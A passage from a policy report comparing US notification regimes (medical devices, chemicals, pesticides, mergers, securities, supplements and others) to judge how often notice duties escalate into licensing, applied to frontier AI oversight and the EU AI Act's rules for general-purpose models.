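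The 1938 system probably sped up the US move to approval by some years, by giving the FDA trained reviewers and a success it could cite. It is much less likely to have determined whether approval came at all, because the chance of approval without the duty (*p*₀ in the terms used earlier) was already high for drugs.

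## Medical devices, chemicals and pesticides: three more cases of escalation

As it had with drugs, Congress replaced milder rules with approval requirements for pesticides in 1964, medical devices in 1990 and industrial chemicals in 2016. The device and chemical laws had started as notice-and-wait rules, like the 1938 drug law. The pesticide law is a better test of the slippery-slope objection because it had started as something closer to plain notification.

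### Devices before 1976

The 1938 Act banned adulterated or misbranded medical devices but provided for no review before sale. After Congress introduced drug approval in 1962, the FDA began to classify some devices as drugs. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes two cases in which federal courts upheld this, one about a nylon loop for tying off blood vessels and the other about a disk for testing antibiotics. The agency also classified contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy-test kits as drugs. Critics of visibility duties could fairly cite this as an agency stretching its approval power, though no notification duty had led to it.

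Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all wanted a law specifically for devices. In 1970 a government study group recommended reviewing some of them before sale, with more scrutiny for the newer and more hazardous ones. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale late that year, and by 1975 reports had linked it to at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages. A House committee also cited failing pacemakers and dangerous eye infections after lens implants. Many in Congress already favored some kind of approval, and in February 1974 the Senate had passed a bill to let the FDA require all devices to be safe and effective before they reached the market (U.S. Senate committee report, 1975).

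### The 90-day notice and substantial equivalence

The Medical Device Amendments, which President Ford signed on May 28, 1976, sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices only had to follow general rules on matters such as manufacturing and labeling. Class II devices also had to meet a performance standard. Class III covered devices that supported life or might pose an unreasonable risk, if neither general rules nor a standard could make them reasonably safe. Makers of Class III devices needed FDA approval, so the act contained a licensing rule from the start.

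For all other devices, Section 510(k) required a manufacturer to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it began selling a new one. If the agency did not respond, the manufacturer could start selling it on day 91.

The notice had to show that the new device was "substantially equivalent" to a device on the market before the act. A company with a new surgical clamp, for example, would name an old clamp with the same intended use and explain why any differences didn't matter. If the FDA agreed, the new clamp could go on sale under the same rules as the old one. Otherwise, it automatically fell into Class III, and the company had to apply for approval or persuade the agency to reclassify it.

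Substantial equivalence means only that a new device is comparable to an older one. The FDA had never systematically reviewed the older Class I and Class II devices, so a new device could be equivalent to an unsafe one. The agency repeatedly said that clearing a device did not mean it had found the device safe or effective, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1996.

Congress had expected the notice to play a modest part. For Class III devices, it was a temporary route, available until the FDA required approval applications for the older devices of the same type. But the FDA was short of staff. It told Congress in 1987 that reviewing an approval application took about 1,200 hours of staff time, compared with 20 for a notice. It was then receiving more than 5,000 notices and about 100 approval applications a year. The Institute of Medicine estimated that moving even 1% more of the new products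 to full approval could have required 25 more employees.

So the FDA interpreted "substantially equivalent" generously. It let companies compare a new device with a recent one, which its maker had compared with an older one, and so on back to 1976. Between 1977 and 1982, 128 Class III products reached the market through approval and 1,007 through notices. The agency received 19,431 notices from 1976 to 1982 and found only 333 of the devices (1.7%) not equivalent.

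Reviewers also began to ask for more evidence. Under guidance the FDA issued in 1986, a company whose device used new technology might have to submit laboratory, animal or clinical tests. According to a first-hand history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, FDLI (2019), staff broadened the comparison into a "mini-approval process". This supports the critics, because officials were expanding what a notice required before Congress told them to. But the same flexibility spared many manufacturers the much longer approval process.

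### How the notice became a clearance

Congressional investigators criticized the FDA for most of the 1980s. A House subcommittee titled its 1983 report *Medical Device Regulation: The FDA's Neglected Child*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, complained in *Medical Devices* (1989) that the agency let most devices through without direct evidence that they were safe and effective, and called for the statute to define substantial equivalence. In February 1990 the agency's handling of the Björk-Shiley heart valve came under attack at another hearing, which the Institute of Medicine says built political support for the new law.

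The FDA wanted the definition too, because it feared that a court would reject its generous interpretation and force many new devices into full approval. It asked Congress to write that interpretation into law. Companies that relied on the 510(k) route also stood to gain.

Section 12 of the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* defined substantial equivalence. A device qualifies if it has the same intended use as the older device and the FDA "by order has found" that it meets one of two conditions. Either it has the same technological characteristics, or the company has shown that it is as safe and effective as a device already lawfully on sale and raises no different safety questions.

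Those four words made the notice a request for permission. A company could no longer start selling on day 91, because its device did not legally count as equivalent until the FDA issued an order. The change came 14 years after the original act, and it was easy to miss because it was part of a definition that the agency had requested for other reasons. A developer reading a draft AI law would need to check its definitions as carefully as its list of duties.

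The agency still calls a favorable order a "clearance" and reserves "approval" for Class III applications. Clearance usually requires much less evidence, but both are forms of licensing.

The wait for an order soon got longer. The median review time rose from just under 90 days in fiscal year 1991 to 230 days, then fell to 152 in 1994. Over the next two years, the FDA assigned 50% more staff to the work, and the median returned to about 90 days. The 1990 Act may not have caused the delays, but it required companies to wait through them. The act let a company challenge an unfavorable order in court, but this did not help companies still waiting for an order.

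In 1997 Congress exempted most Class I devices and some Class II devices from the 510(k) requirement so that the FDA could concentrate on riskier ones. Makers of exempt devices need only register their facilities, list their devices and follow the general rules (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Thousands of notices a year still went through clearance, and the FDA rarely refused one outright. From 1976 to 2009 it found between 1% and 4% of each year's notices not equivalent. Even among devices with new technological characteristics, it found 99.5% equivalent in fiscal years 2005 to 2007.

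These figures make the process look easier than it was. Of the 49,319 notices from fiscal years 1989 to 1996, about 22% were still open or had ended without a ruling on equivalence. Some companies had withdrawn their notices or failed to answer the FDA's questions, perhaps because they expected a rejection, although others had filed duplicates or turned out not to need clearance.

### New chemicals and the end of silence

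The Toxic Substances Control Act, also passed in 1976, had a similar 90-day rule. A company that planned to make or import a new chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice. The company could begin after 90 days unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted to protect people or the environment from it.

The EPA estimated that it had made formal determinations on only about 20% of submissions before 2016, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The rule about agency silence therefore mattered far more for chemicals than for drugs.

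In 2016 Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. A company must now wait to make a new chemical until the EPA has determined what risk it poses and taken any action the law requires, such as limiting how much the company may produce. The change came 40 years after the act it amended and was not prompted by any one disaster. A House committee was concerned about the EPA's slow pace and its difficulty using its powers, according to the GAO. The chemical industry's main trade group, the American Chemistry Council, supported the 2016 law, largely because it wanted one credible national system instead of a growing variety of state rules.

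Of the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, typically fewer than 10% took 90 days or less, and between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days, depending on the year. Of the notices it received in 2018, 10% were still under review in May 2022. The National Law Review puts the number of completed reviews at 1,163.

Officially, however, the EPA missed almost no deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day period, and the agency told the GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all late cases. The EPA found only 22 exceptions, which it attributed to data-entry errors. The statute also lets the EPA extend a review by up to 90 days, but the agency must publish its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. Between 2016 and the GAO's report, the EPA used that procedure once, after a government shutdown.

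A company could refuse to suspend the clock, but it can't start production without a determination, and it presumably doesn't want to force a decision from an agency that says it lacks information. Suspension is therefore voluntary in much the same sense as a developer's decision to delay an AI model at the White House's request. Because suspension also leaves the statutory deadline unchanged, someone who read only the law would greatly underestimate the wait.

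The EPA attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of people and money. In June 2022 its new-chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is essential to the reviews. The agency estimated that the program had half the resources it needed. Companies also caused some delays by sending information late or leaving it out, and the EPA then often had to redo its risk assessments, sometimes more than once for the same chemical.

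The American Chemistry Council complains in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Stifling U.S. Innovation* that late reviews disrupt research spending and product launches. The trade magazine Chemical Processing cites the council's count that the EPA had met its deadlines for 28 of 399 chemicals under review. It also quotes Bennett of the group PEER, a critic of the council, who blamed companies for sending poor information to a staff of 36 scientists. Industry representatives told the GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so delays can prolong exposure to the older ones. An environmental health group replied that Congress had wanted thorough reviews and that speed was the wrong measure.

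The complaints continued into 2025, when the GAO published a follow-up based on interviews with selected manufacturers. Manufacturing Dive reported that one company was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. Some manufacturers wanted the agency to improve the approval process by hiring more reviewers and giving companies a clearer timeline, rather than return to the old rule.

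### Pesticides registered "under protest"

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required companies to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before shipping them between states. Its main purpose was to ensure that labels were accurate and gave adequate warnings. The secretary of agriculture could tell a company that its product did not comply with the law but could not reject the application or cancel an existing registration. If the company insisted, the department had to register the product "under protest".

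The pesticide rule was even milder than the original rules for devices and chemicals, judged by what happened when the government objected. It closely resembled the AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, and it lasted 17 years.

Rachel Carson's best-selling book *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a national controversy by describing the damage they did to wildlife. In May 1963 President Kennedy released *Use of Pesticides*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. He wrote in its preface that he had already asked agencies to prepare legislative proposals. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the committee acknowledged the benefits of pesticides but sharply criticized federal controls and wanted Congress to go much further.

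Protest registration was hard to defend in that atmosphere, because the government could conclude that a pesticide broke the law, record its objection, and still have to register it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened one session of a U.S. Senate subcommittee's hearings with what he called a serious matter, the public release of the names of products registered under protest. Such a list would embarrass the department as well as the manufacturers, which fits the blame asymmetry in the slippery-slope argument.

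Congress ended registration under protest on May 12, 1964. *Public Law 88-305* (1964) lists this as one of its purposes, and its last section terminated all existing protest registrations immediately. According to *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) Enforcement*, the secretary could now refuse to register unsafe or ineffective pesticides and could remove them from the market. Companies gained a procedure for appeals. The act also put registration numbers on labels. If protest registration had continued, customers could easily have mistaken the number for an endorsement of a product the government had objected to.

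The 1964 Act made registration a license. The program moved to the new EPA in 1970, and the next major law, the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972, changed the license's purpose by requiring the agency to consider a pesticide's effects on the environment and weigh the costs and benefits of its use. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that the EPA also had to classify each pesticide for general or restricted use. Companies that had accepted a labeling rule in 1947 therefore had to satisfy an environmental regulator 25 years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law* calls the 1972 revision the basis of current policy.

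Manufacturers got some protection in return. farmdoc daily (2026), an agricultural policy publication, argues that a pesticide company can use the label to blame harm on a farmer who failed to follow it. It also says that pesticide law has always been designed primarily to protect the industry. That is hard to reconcile with the 1964 Act, which took away companies' right to sell over the government's objection. But a company that has already paid for approval may well come to value the protection, which could make the approval requirement harder to repeal.

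### The three changes compared

| | Medical devices | Chemicals | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 90-day notice, then sale unless the FDA objected | 90-day notice, then production unless the EPA acted | Registration that the government could not refuse |
| Years until approval | 14 (1976–1990) | 40 (1976–2016) | 17 (1947–1964) |
| Trigger | Critical audits and hearings, then a heart-valve scandal | Long frustration with a slow and weak program | Public alarm and a critical report by scientists |
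| Who asked for change | Congressional investigators, and the FDA for the definition | Legislators, with industry support | The president and his science advisers |
| Statute or practice | Practice first, then statute | Statute, after which suspensions stretched the deadline | Statute |

Pesticides are the critics' best evidence that registration leads to licensing. The secretary of agriculture could not refuse to register a pesticide in 1947 but could by 1964, so the registry did become a licensing system. However, the alarm over pesticides came from outside the registry, and Congress had other models for an approval rule, including the drug law it had strengthened in 1962. Registration probably made the change easier by giving the department a record of products it objected to, but it is much less clear that Congress would have left pesticides alone without a registry.

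The history of the chemicals law suggests that a power to intervene may not satisfy demands for control. The EPA had such a power for 40 years but could use it only after establishing an unreasonable risk. It made a formal determination on only a fifth of submissions, and Congress eventually required one for every new chemical. An AI law that lets officials stop a dangerous model could face the same pressure for more control if they have too few staff to examine most models before the deadline.

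## Regimes where notification stayed notification

Congress passed a notice-and-wait rule for company mergers in 1976, the same year as the 90-day rules for medical devices and chemicals. The device and chemical rules later became approval requirements. After 50 years, the merger rule still lets companies go ahead if the government does nothing.

### Mergers

Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, officials could find out about a merger after it had happened. The House report on the act, quoted in the Chamber of Commerce's *Amended Complaint* (2025), cited the difficulty of "unscrambling" a completed merger as a reason for early notice.

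The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* (2017) requires companies planning a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days. Before the period ends, either agency can demand more documents, in what lawyers call a second request. The companies then wait up to 30 more days after they supply the documents. Only a federal district court can extend the wait beyond that, and an agency that wants to block the deal has to ask a judge for an injunction. The government may still sue after the merger, even if it took no action during the waiting period.

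Officials intervene in few deals. The FTC counted 2,006 notified transactions in fiscal year 2025 and 18 enforcement actions by the two agencies. According to Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, the agencies issued 41 second requests, about 2.1% of the total.

A second request is a heavy burden, however. Mondaq reports the FTC's own estimate that one costs an average of $4.3 million and adds 7.9 months. An agency can impose that delay without going to a judge, and some companies give up. In two of the FTC's eight actions in 2025, the parties abandoned the deal before any lawsuit. Companies can also agree to wait longer than the statutory 30 days, and in long investigations they often do. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson 2026) describes the suit that the FTC and several states filed on December 2 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after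 both companies had certified that they had supplied the documents. Such an agreement probably explains the gap. These agreements resemble the "voluntary" suspensions in the chemicals program, except that the FTC then had to go to court to stop the deal.

Congress has changed the merger notification rule without moving it toward requiring approval. In 2000 it lengthened the second waiting period from 20 days to 30, but also raised the minimum size of deals that companies must report and told each agency to appoint a senior official to hear complaints about excessive requests. More recently, the FTC has moved toward challenging mergers only in federal court instead of also using its in-house tribunal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that fighting this change could make "your life more difficult" (Law360, *FTC's Ferguson*).

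### The fight over the merger form

The notice did come to require more information. In 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer form, which took effect in February 2025. BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that, by the agency's estimate, the new form took an average of 105 hours to fill in, compared with 37 for the old one. American Action Forum, a policy institute, puts the added cost at $139.3 million and lists the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable among the groups that sued.

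The act lets the FTC require only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break antitrust law. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of February 12, Judge Jeremy Kernodle struck down the new form because the FTC had not shown that its benefits would reasonably outweigh its costs. The FTC had pointed to the expense of second requests, but Kernodle found that it had not explained why investigating a few deals closely was worse than burdening every filer. If each second request costs $4.3 million, the longer form would have had to prevent about 32 a year for the savings to cover its cost, and there were only 41 in fiscal 2025. The form might also have helped officials catch harmful deals they would otherwise have missed, but the FTC had to demonstrate that benefit too.

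On March 19 an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so the FTC had to accept the old form again (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC's Motion to Stay Ruling*, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the FTC may write another form whatever the outcome of the case. The court has paused the appeal until December 31 while officials work on one (Gibson Dunn, *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, 2026).

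Critics of visibility duties can fairly cite this episode as an example of an agency trying to nearly triple a filing burden without a vote in Congress. But even under the longer form, companies could still have merged if the agencies took no action.

Penalties for not filing properly can be large. Robinson mentions a proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR for alleged filing violations.

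### Securities

When Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929, many states already had laws that let officials forbid the sale of shares they considered unfair or too risky. Massachusetts used such a power as late as 1980 to keep ordinary residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering. The federal act instead requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to disclose its business, finances and risks in a registration statement, which takes effect after 20 days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can block or suspend a statement that is incomplete or misleading, but not because the investment is bad. The act also makes it illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has endorsed the shares.

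Companies rarely use the 20-day rule. An amendment normally restarts the count, and a company usually wants to set its share price just before the sale, since a price fixed 20 days earlier may be out of date. So it files a notice that delays its registration indefinitely, answers the SEC staff's comments, and asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective on a chosen day. By the test of silence, this turns a notice-and-wait rule into a request for permission.

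The SEC has used this control over timing to influence matters that the act does not clearly let it decide. In 2012 the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, planned to make its shareholders settle disputes by arbitration instead of suing. The SEC's staff indicated that they would not speed up the registration, and Carlyle dropped the plan. In 2025 the SEC announced that mandatory arbitration clauses would no longer affect whether it speeds up a registration.

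The 20-day rule still has some value. During the fall 2025 government shutdown, when most SEC staff were at home, several companies removed the delaying notice and went public after 20 days. Applicants under a true licensing law would have had to wait for the government to reopen. Since 2005, large companies with a long record of public reporting have also been able to file registration statements that take effect immediately. The securities statute has remained a disclosure law for 93 years, but for most first-time issuers the SEC's approval of the timing works much like a license.

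### Dietary supplements

In the early 1990s the FDA tried to apply its approval rules for food additives to some supplements. It argued, for example, that black currant oil became an additive when a company put it in a capsule. Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument in 1993. Supplement makers and their customers campaigned hard against the agency, and the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 exempted supplement ingredients from the additive rules.

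Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company that wants to use an ingredient not sold in the United States before October 15, 1994, must generally notify the FDA 75 days before it starts selling the supplement and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA can object, but it doesn't issue approvals, and in court the government has to prove that a supplement is unsafe.

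Congress kept this rule even after a visible disaster. Companies sold ephedra, a stimulant herb, for weight loss and athletic performance, and doctors linked it to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The FDA proposed limits in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, a year after the death of Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old professional baseball pitcher who had been taking it. Ephedra was an old ingredient, so the 75-day notice had not applied to it. In 2006 Congress required companies to report serious injuries and deaths to the FDA, but it did not require approval for all supplements, much as it had for drugs after thalidomide.

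This restraint may have left the public less protected. The FDA estimated in 2016 that more than 5,000 new supplements reached the market each year, yet it had received fewer than 1,000 notices since 1994. Many of those products contained only old ingredients, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some companies didn't file required notices.

### Genetically modified crops

Since 1992 the FDA has invited developers of genetically modified crops to discuss the safety of their foods before selling them. A developer submits a summary of its data, and the FDA, if satisfied, replies that it has no further questions. The developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

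In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make this compulsory, with a notice at least 120 days before sale. A few months earlier, StarLink, a modified corn that the EPA had allowed only in animal feed, had turned up in taco shells and led to large recalls. The government had announced its plan before that discovery, so the recalls did not cause it. The FDA never adopted the rule.

A rule requiring consultation would perhaps have changed little, because developers already consulted the FDA routinely. They did so largely because food companies and foreign buyers did not want a crop that the agency had questions about. If developers never sell a crop without the FDA's letter, the voluntary program is close to de facto licensing. That makes it the most awkward of these cases for defenders of voluntary AI testing, who might otherwise cite it as proof that such programs stay mild. Reviews by other agencies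 also complicate the comparison. Many of these crops needed clearance from the Department of Agriculture, and those that produce their own pesticide needed the EPA's approval, so a developer that ignored the FDA would still have faced review.

### Two rules that became looser

Food packaging moved from approval to notification. From 1958, a substance that might migrate from a package into food generally needed an FDA regulation permitting its use, and a petition for one could take years. In 1997 Congress created a faster route, in which the manufacturer submits its safety data and may sell the substance after 120 days unless the FDA objects. The manufacturer still has to show that the substance is safe, so the FDA can object without proving that it is dangerous.

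The agency also kept the power to end a notification. In January 2025 it declared that 35 notifications for grease-proofing chemicals were no longer effective, after manufacturers had stopped selling the chemicals. They were PFAS, which break down very slowly in the environment. That danger emerged over many years, and Congress did not bring back general approval.

Crash reports for automated vehicles are a different kind of notice because companies file them after an accident. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01*, which covered both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* reports that the order went to 108 companies and quotes the agency's acting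 head as hoping the data would also "help instill public confidence".

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first required reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. California already had a licensing system and suspended the company's permits, but the federal government did not create one.

NHTSA narrowed the duty to report crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report the worst crashes, where the original order gave them one. Withholding a report can still cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the program but complained that the new order did little about underreporting.

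NHTSA's crash reporting order, issued in April 2025, remains in force and expires in April 2028. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), the agency refused requests to add near misses to the reporting requirements, estimated the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, and said it planned a permanent rule. It had intended to propose that rule in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

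NHTSA is also working on standards for how driverless cars must behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests that let manufacturers know "with certainty" whether they comply. American carmakers certify their own compliance with such standards, so new ones would not in themselves require approval. But a driverless vehicle that does not meet the existing standards needs an exemption, and Techdirt, a technology blog, describes an investigation of Tesla for deploying its Cybercab without seeking one. The exemption requirement comes from older rules about vehicle design, not from crash reporting.

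### Ten regimes compared

| Regime | Starting duty | Trigger or main pressure | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Deemed approval after 60 days | Thalidomide, with a reform bill pending | Licensing | 1938–1962 (24) |
| Medical devices | 90-day notice-and-wait rule | Critical audits, then a heart-valve scandal | Licensing | 1976–1990 (14) |
| Industrial chemicals | 90-day notice-and-wait rule | Frustration with a weak program | Licensing | 1976–2016 (40) |
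| Pesticides | Registration that officials could not refuse | *Silent Spring* and a scientists' report | Licensing | 1947–1964 (17) |
| Mergers | 30-day notice-and-wait rule | Agency wish for more information | Same rule, with a longer form that a court struck down | 1976–2026 (50) |
| Securities | Registration that takes effect after 20 days | Repeated financial scandals | Disclosure in law, but the SEC controls most timing | 1933–2026 (93) |
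| New supplement ingredients | 75-day notice-and-wait rule | Ephedra deaths | Same rule, plus injury reports | 1994–2026 (32) |
| Genetically modified crops | Voluntary consultation | Public concern about modified food | Mandatory notice proposed and dropped, while developers kept consulting | 1992–2026 (34) |
| Food-contact substances | Approval until 1997, then a 120-day notice-and-wait rule | Slow petitions | Still notice-and-wait | 1997–2026 (29) |
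| Automated-vehicle crashes | Report after a crash | Burden on companies | Narrower reporting | 2021–2026 (5) |

Four of the ten regimes became licensing laws. Someone who gives more weight to practice than to statutes could also count securities and modified crops, for a total of six.

The rules operated for a combined 338 years as notification or something close to it, counting each escalated rule only until it changed. There were four escalations, or about one per 85 years of operation. If the chance were the same every year, a rule of this kind would have about an 11% chance of becoming a licensing law within ten years. Leaving out mergers and securities, which do not threaten anyone's health, raises this to about 19%.

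These figures estimate *p*₁, the chance of approval with the duty. An assumption very generous to the critics is that approval would never have come without the duty, so that *p*₀ is zero. In that case, with *p*₁ at 11%, refusing the duty would be better only if approval were more than eight times as bad as lasting visibility is good. With *p*₁ at 19%, the threshold would be a little over four times. The histories of drugs and pesticides suggest that *p*₀ was well above zero, which would raise both thresholds.

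### Why the quiet cases go missing

These percentages are less meaningful because the ten cases are not a random sample. Drugs, devices, chemicals and pesticides appear in the debate because something dramatic happened to them, and this report includes mergers and supplements for contrast.

Nobody has a complete list of notification rules, so the cases people know about may overstate how often such rules lead to licensing. If ten of 100 notification rules became licensing laws, and writers discussed nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half the cases readers knew about would have escalated, though the true rate was one in ten. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, for example, has required registration since 1938 but rarely features in arguments about slippery slopes.

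Two other biases run the opposite way, toward underestimating escalation. A notification rule that has not escalated may still do so. In 2015, chemicals would have counted as a case where notification lasted, but Congress changed the law the next year. Legislatures also tend to choose notification for products that worry them less and to require approval from the start for those that frighten them, so the escalation rate among existing notice regimes may be too low for a technology that the public fears.

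### What separates the two groups

A visible disaster is a poor predictor of whether a notification regime will become an approval regime. Thalidomide preceded the change in drug law, but ephedra did not lead to required approval for supplements, and the Cruise accident did not lead to required federal approval for driverless cars. Chemical regulation moved toward approval with no single disaster behind it. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 and the financial crisis of 2008, Congress demanded more disclosure and tighter supervision but did not let the SEC judge whether shares were a good investment.

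Physical harm is a better candidate explanation for escalation. All four rules that escalated covered products that could injure or poison people, and the two regimes where the danger is mainly financial never became licensing laws by statute. But supplements, packaging and cars can also hurt people, and their rules did not escalate, so physical harm at most makes escalation possible.

Court oversight seems to be good protection against an agency that gradually stretches its powers, as the FDA did with drugs and devices, but it can't stop a legislature from passing a new law. Merger law has the clearest version, and judges there have protected companies both from blocked deals and from a longer notification form. Congress replaced the court requirements in two other notice regimes. The original chemicals law had required the EPA to seek an injunction if a company formally objected to a proposed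 restriction, and the 1947 pesticide law had required the government to go to court to remove a product it had registered under protest.

An industry's goals appear to matter more than how well it is organized. Supplement makers, with millions of loyal customers, fought for a mild rule and kept it. Chemical manufacturers were at least as well organized, but they supported the 2016 law.

With ten cases and at least four possible explanations, almost any account will fit some of the evidence. Even if the ten were a random sample, four escalations would be compatible with a ten-year chance of escalation anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The cases are also not independent, since the FDA administered five and Congress borrowed ideas from one law for the next. They do show that notification doesn't always lead to an approval requirement, and that a clear statutory deadline isn't enough to prevent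 one.

Frontier AI shares several features with the regimes that escalated. A model that helps someone attack a water system could cause large-scale physical harm, and the public would hear about it at once. Some developers already want stronger rules, and the spread of differing state laws gives them a reason to accept a demanding national system, as it did for chemical manufacturers. Approval would also look more practical than it does for mergers, because there are far fewer frontier models. Officials can't closely investigate 2,000 deals a year, but with enough staff they could examine every frontier model.

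State AI laws such as SB 53 resemble merger law in that officials have to go to court to collect penalties. Voluntary federal testing has no such step. Its closest parallels are modified crops and securities, where companies wait because going ahead without the agency's sign-off would hurt them more than the delay. A few weeks' delay can let a competitor overtake an AI developer's model before it is released. If cooperating with officials is the quickest way to a predictable release date, developers may start waiting for sign-off even when the rules let them go ahead without it.

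## The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The EU and the UK both examine frontier AI models without requiring developers to get permission to release them. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand documents about a model, test it and, if necessary, take it off the market. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement and has no power to stop a release.

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission. The Commission exercises most of its powers over general-purpose models through its AI Office.

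| Article | Subject | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 52 | Which models pose systemic risk, and telling the Commission about them | Notification duty |
| 53 and 55 | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Mostly safety duties with no official decision |
| 91 | Requests for documents and answers | Information access |
| 92 | Evaluations of a model | Testing access |
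| 93 | Requests to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Stop power |
| 101 | Fines | Penalty |

### The threshold, the notice and the provider's duties

The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can change this number without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission says the threshold is under review. Most of the pressure seems to be to loosen it, whereas critics of visibility duties worry that officials will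 gradually tighten such numbers.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power before training begins, so the notice may be due months before release. In the notice, the company only has to show that the model meets the threshold.

The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If it can't prove this, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative, as posing systemic risk, and the company must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment. None of this delays a release, because Article 52 sets no waiting period before release.

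Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists four more duties. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model from theft and tampering. The provider carries out these duties itself and does not need official approval of the results before release.

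### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to show the Commission that it meets its duties some other way.

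A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework setting out how it will measure risks and which risks it will accept. For each new model, it writes a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies submit both documents to the European Commission through a secure platform.

The Model Report is due by the time the company releases the model in the EU. It can come up to 15 business days later if the company promptly sends a shorter interim report and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. A company could therefore send the report on the morning of the release, leaving the Office no time to read it first. Signatories promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but they make that judgment themselves, as developers would have done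 under SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but according to Christoph, the Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies can expect more requests for information.

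### Documents, weights and source code

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines.

If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

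The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), define this access broadly. Officials may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model, but it must consider any business ties they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months.

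It is less clear whether officials can use these powers before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that they can, but Article 92 does not say when an evaluation may take place. A company could refuse early access by citing the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the duty to notify can arise during training, and Article 55 covers risks from development, so the Commission would have a reasonable case for testing early.

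Even on the Commission's reading, the Act does not give officials a routine testing period before each release. They must request access to a model for one of the reasons in Article 92. A company can release an ordinary new model without offering it to the Office for testing.

### How the Commission could stop a model

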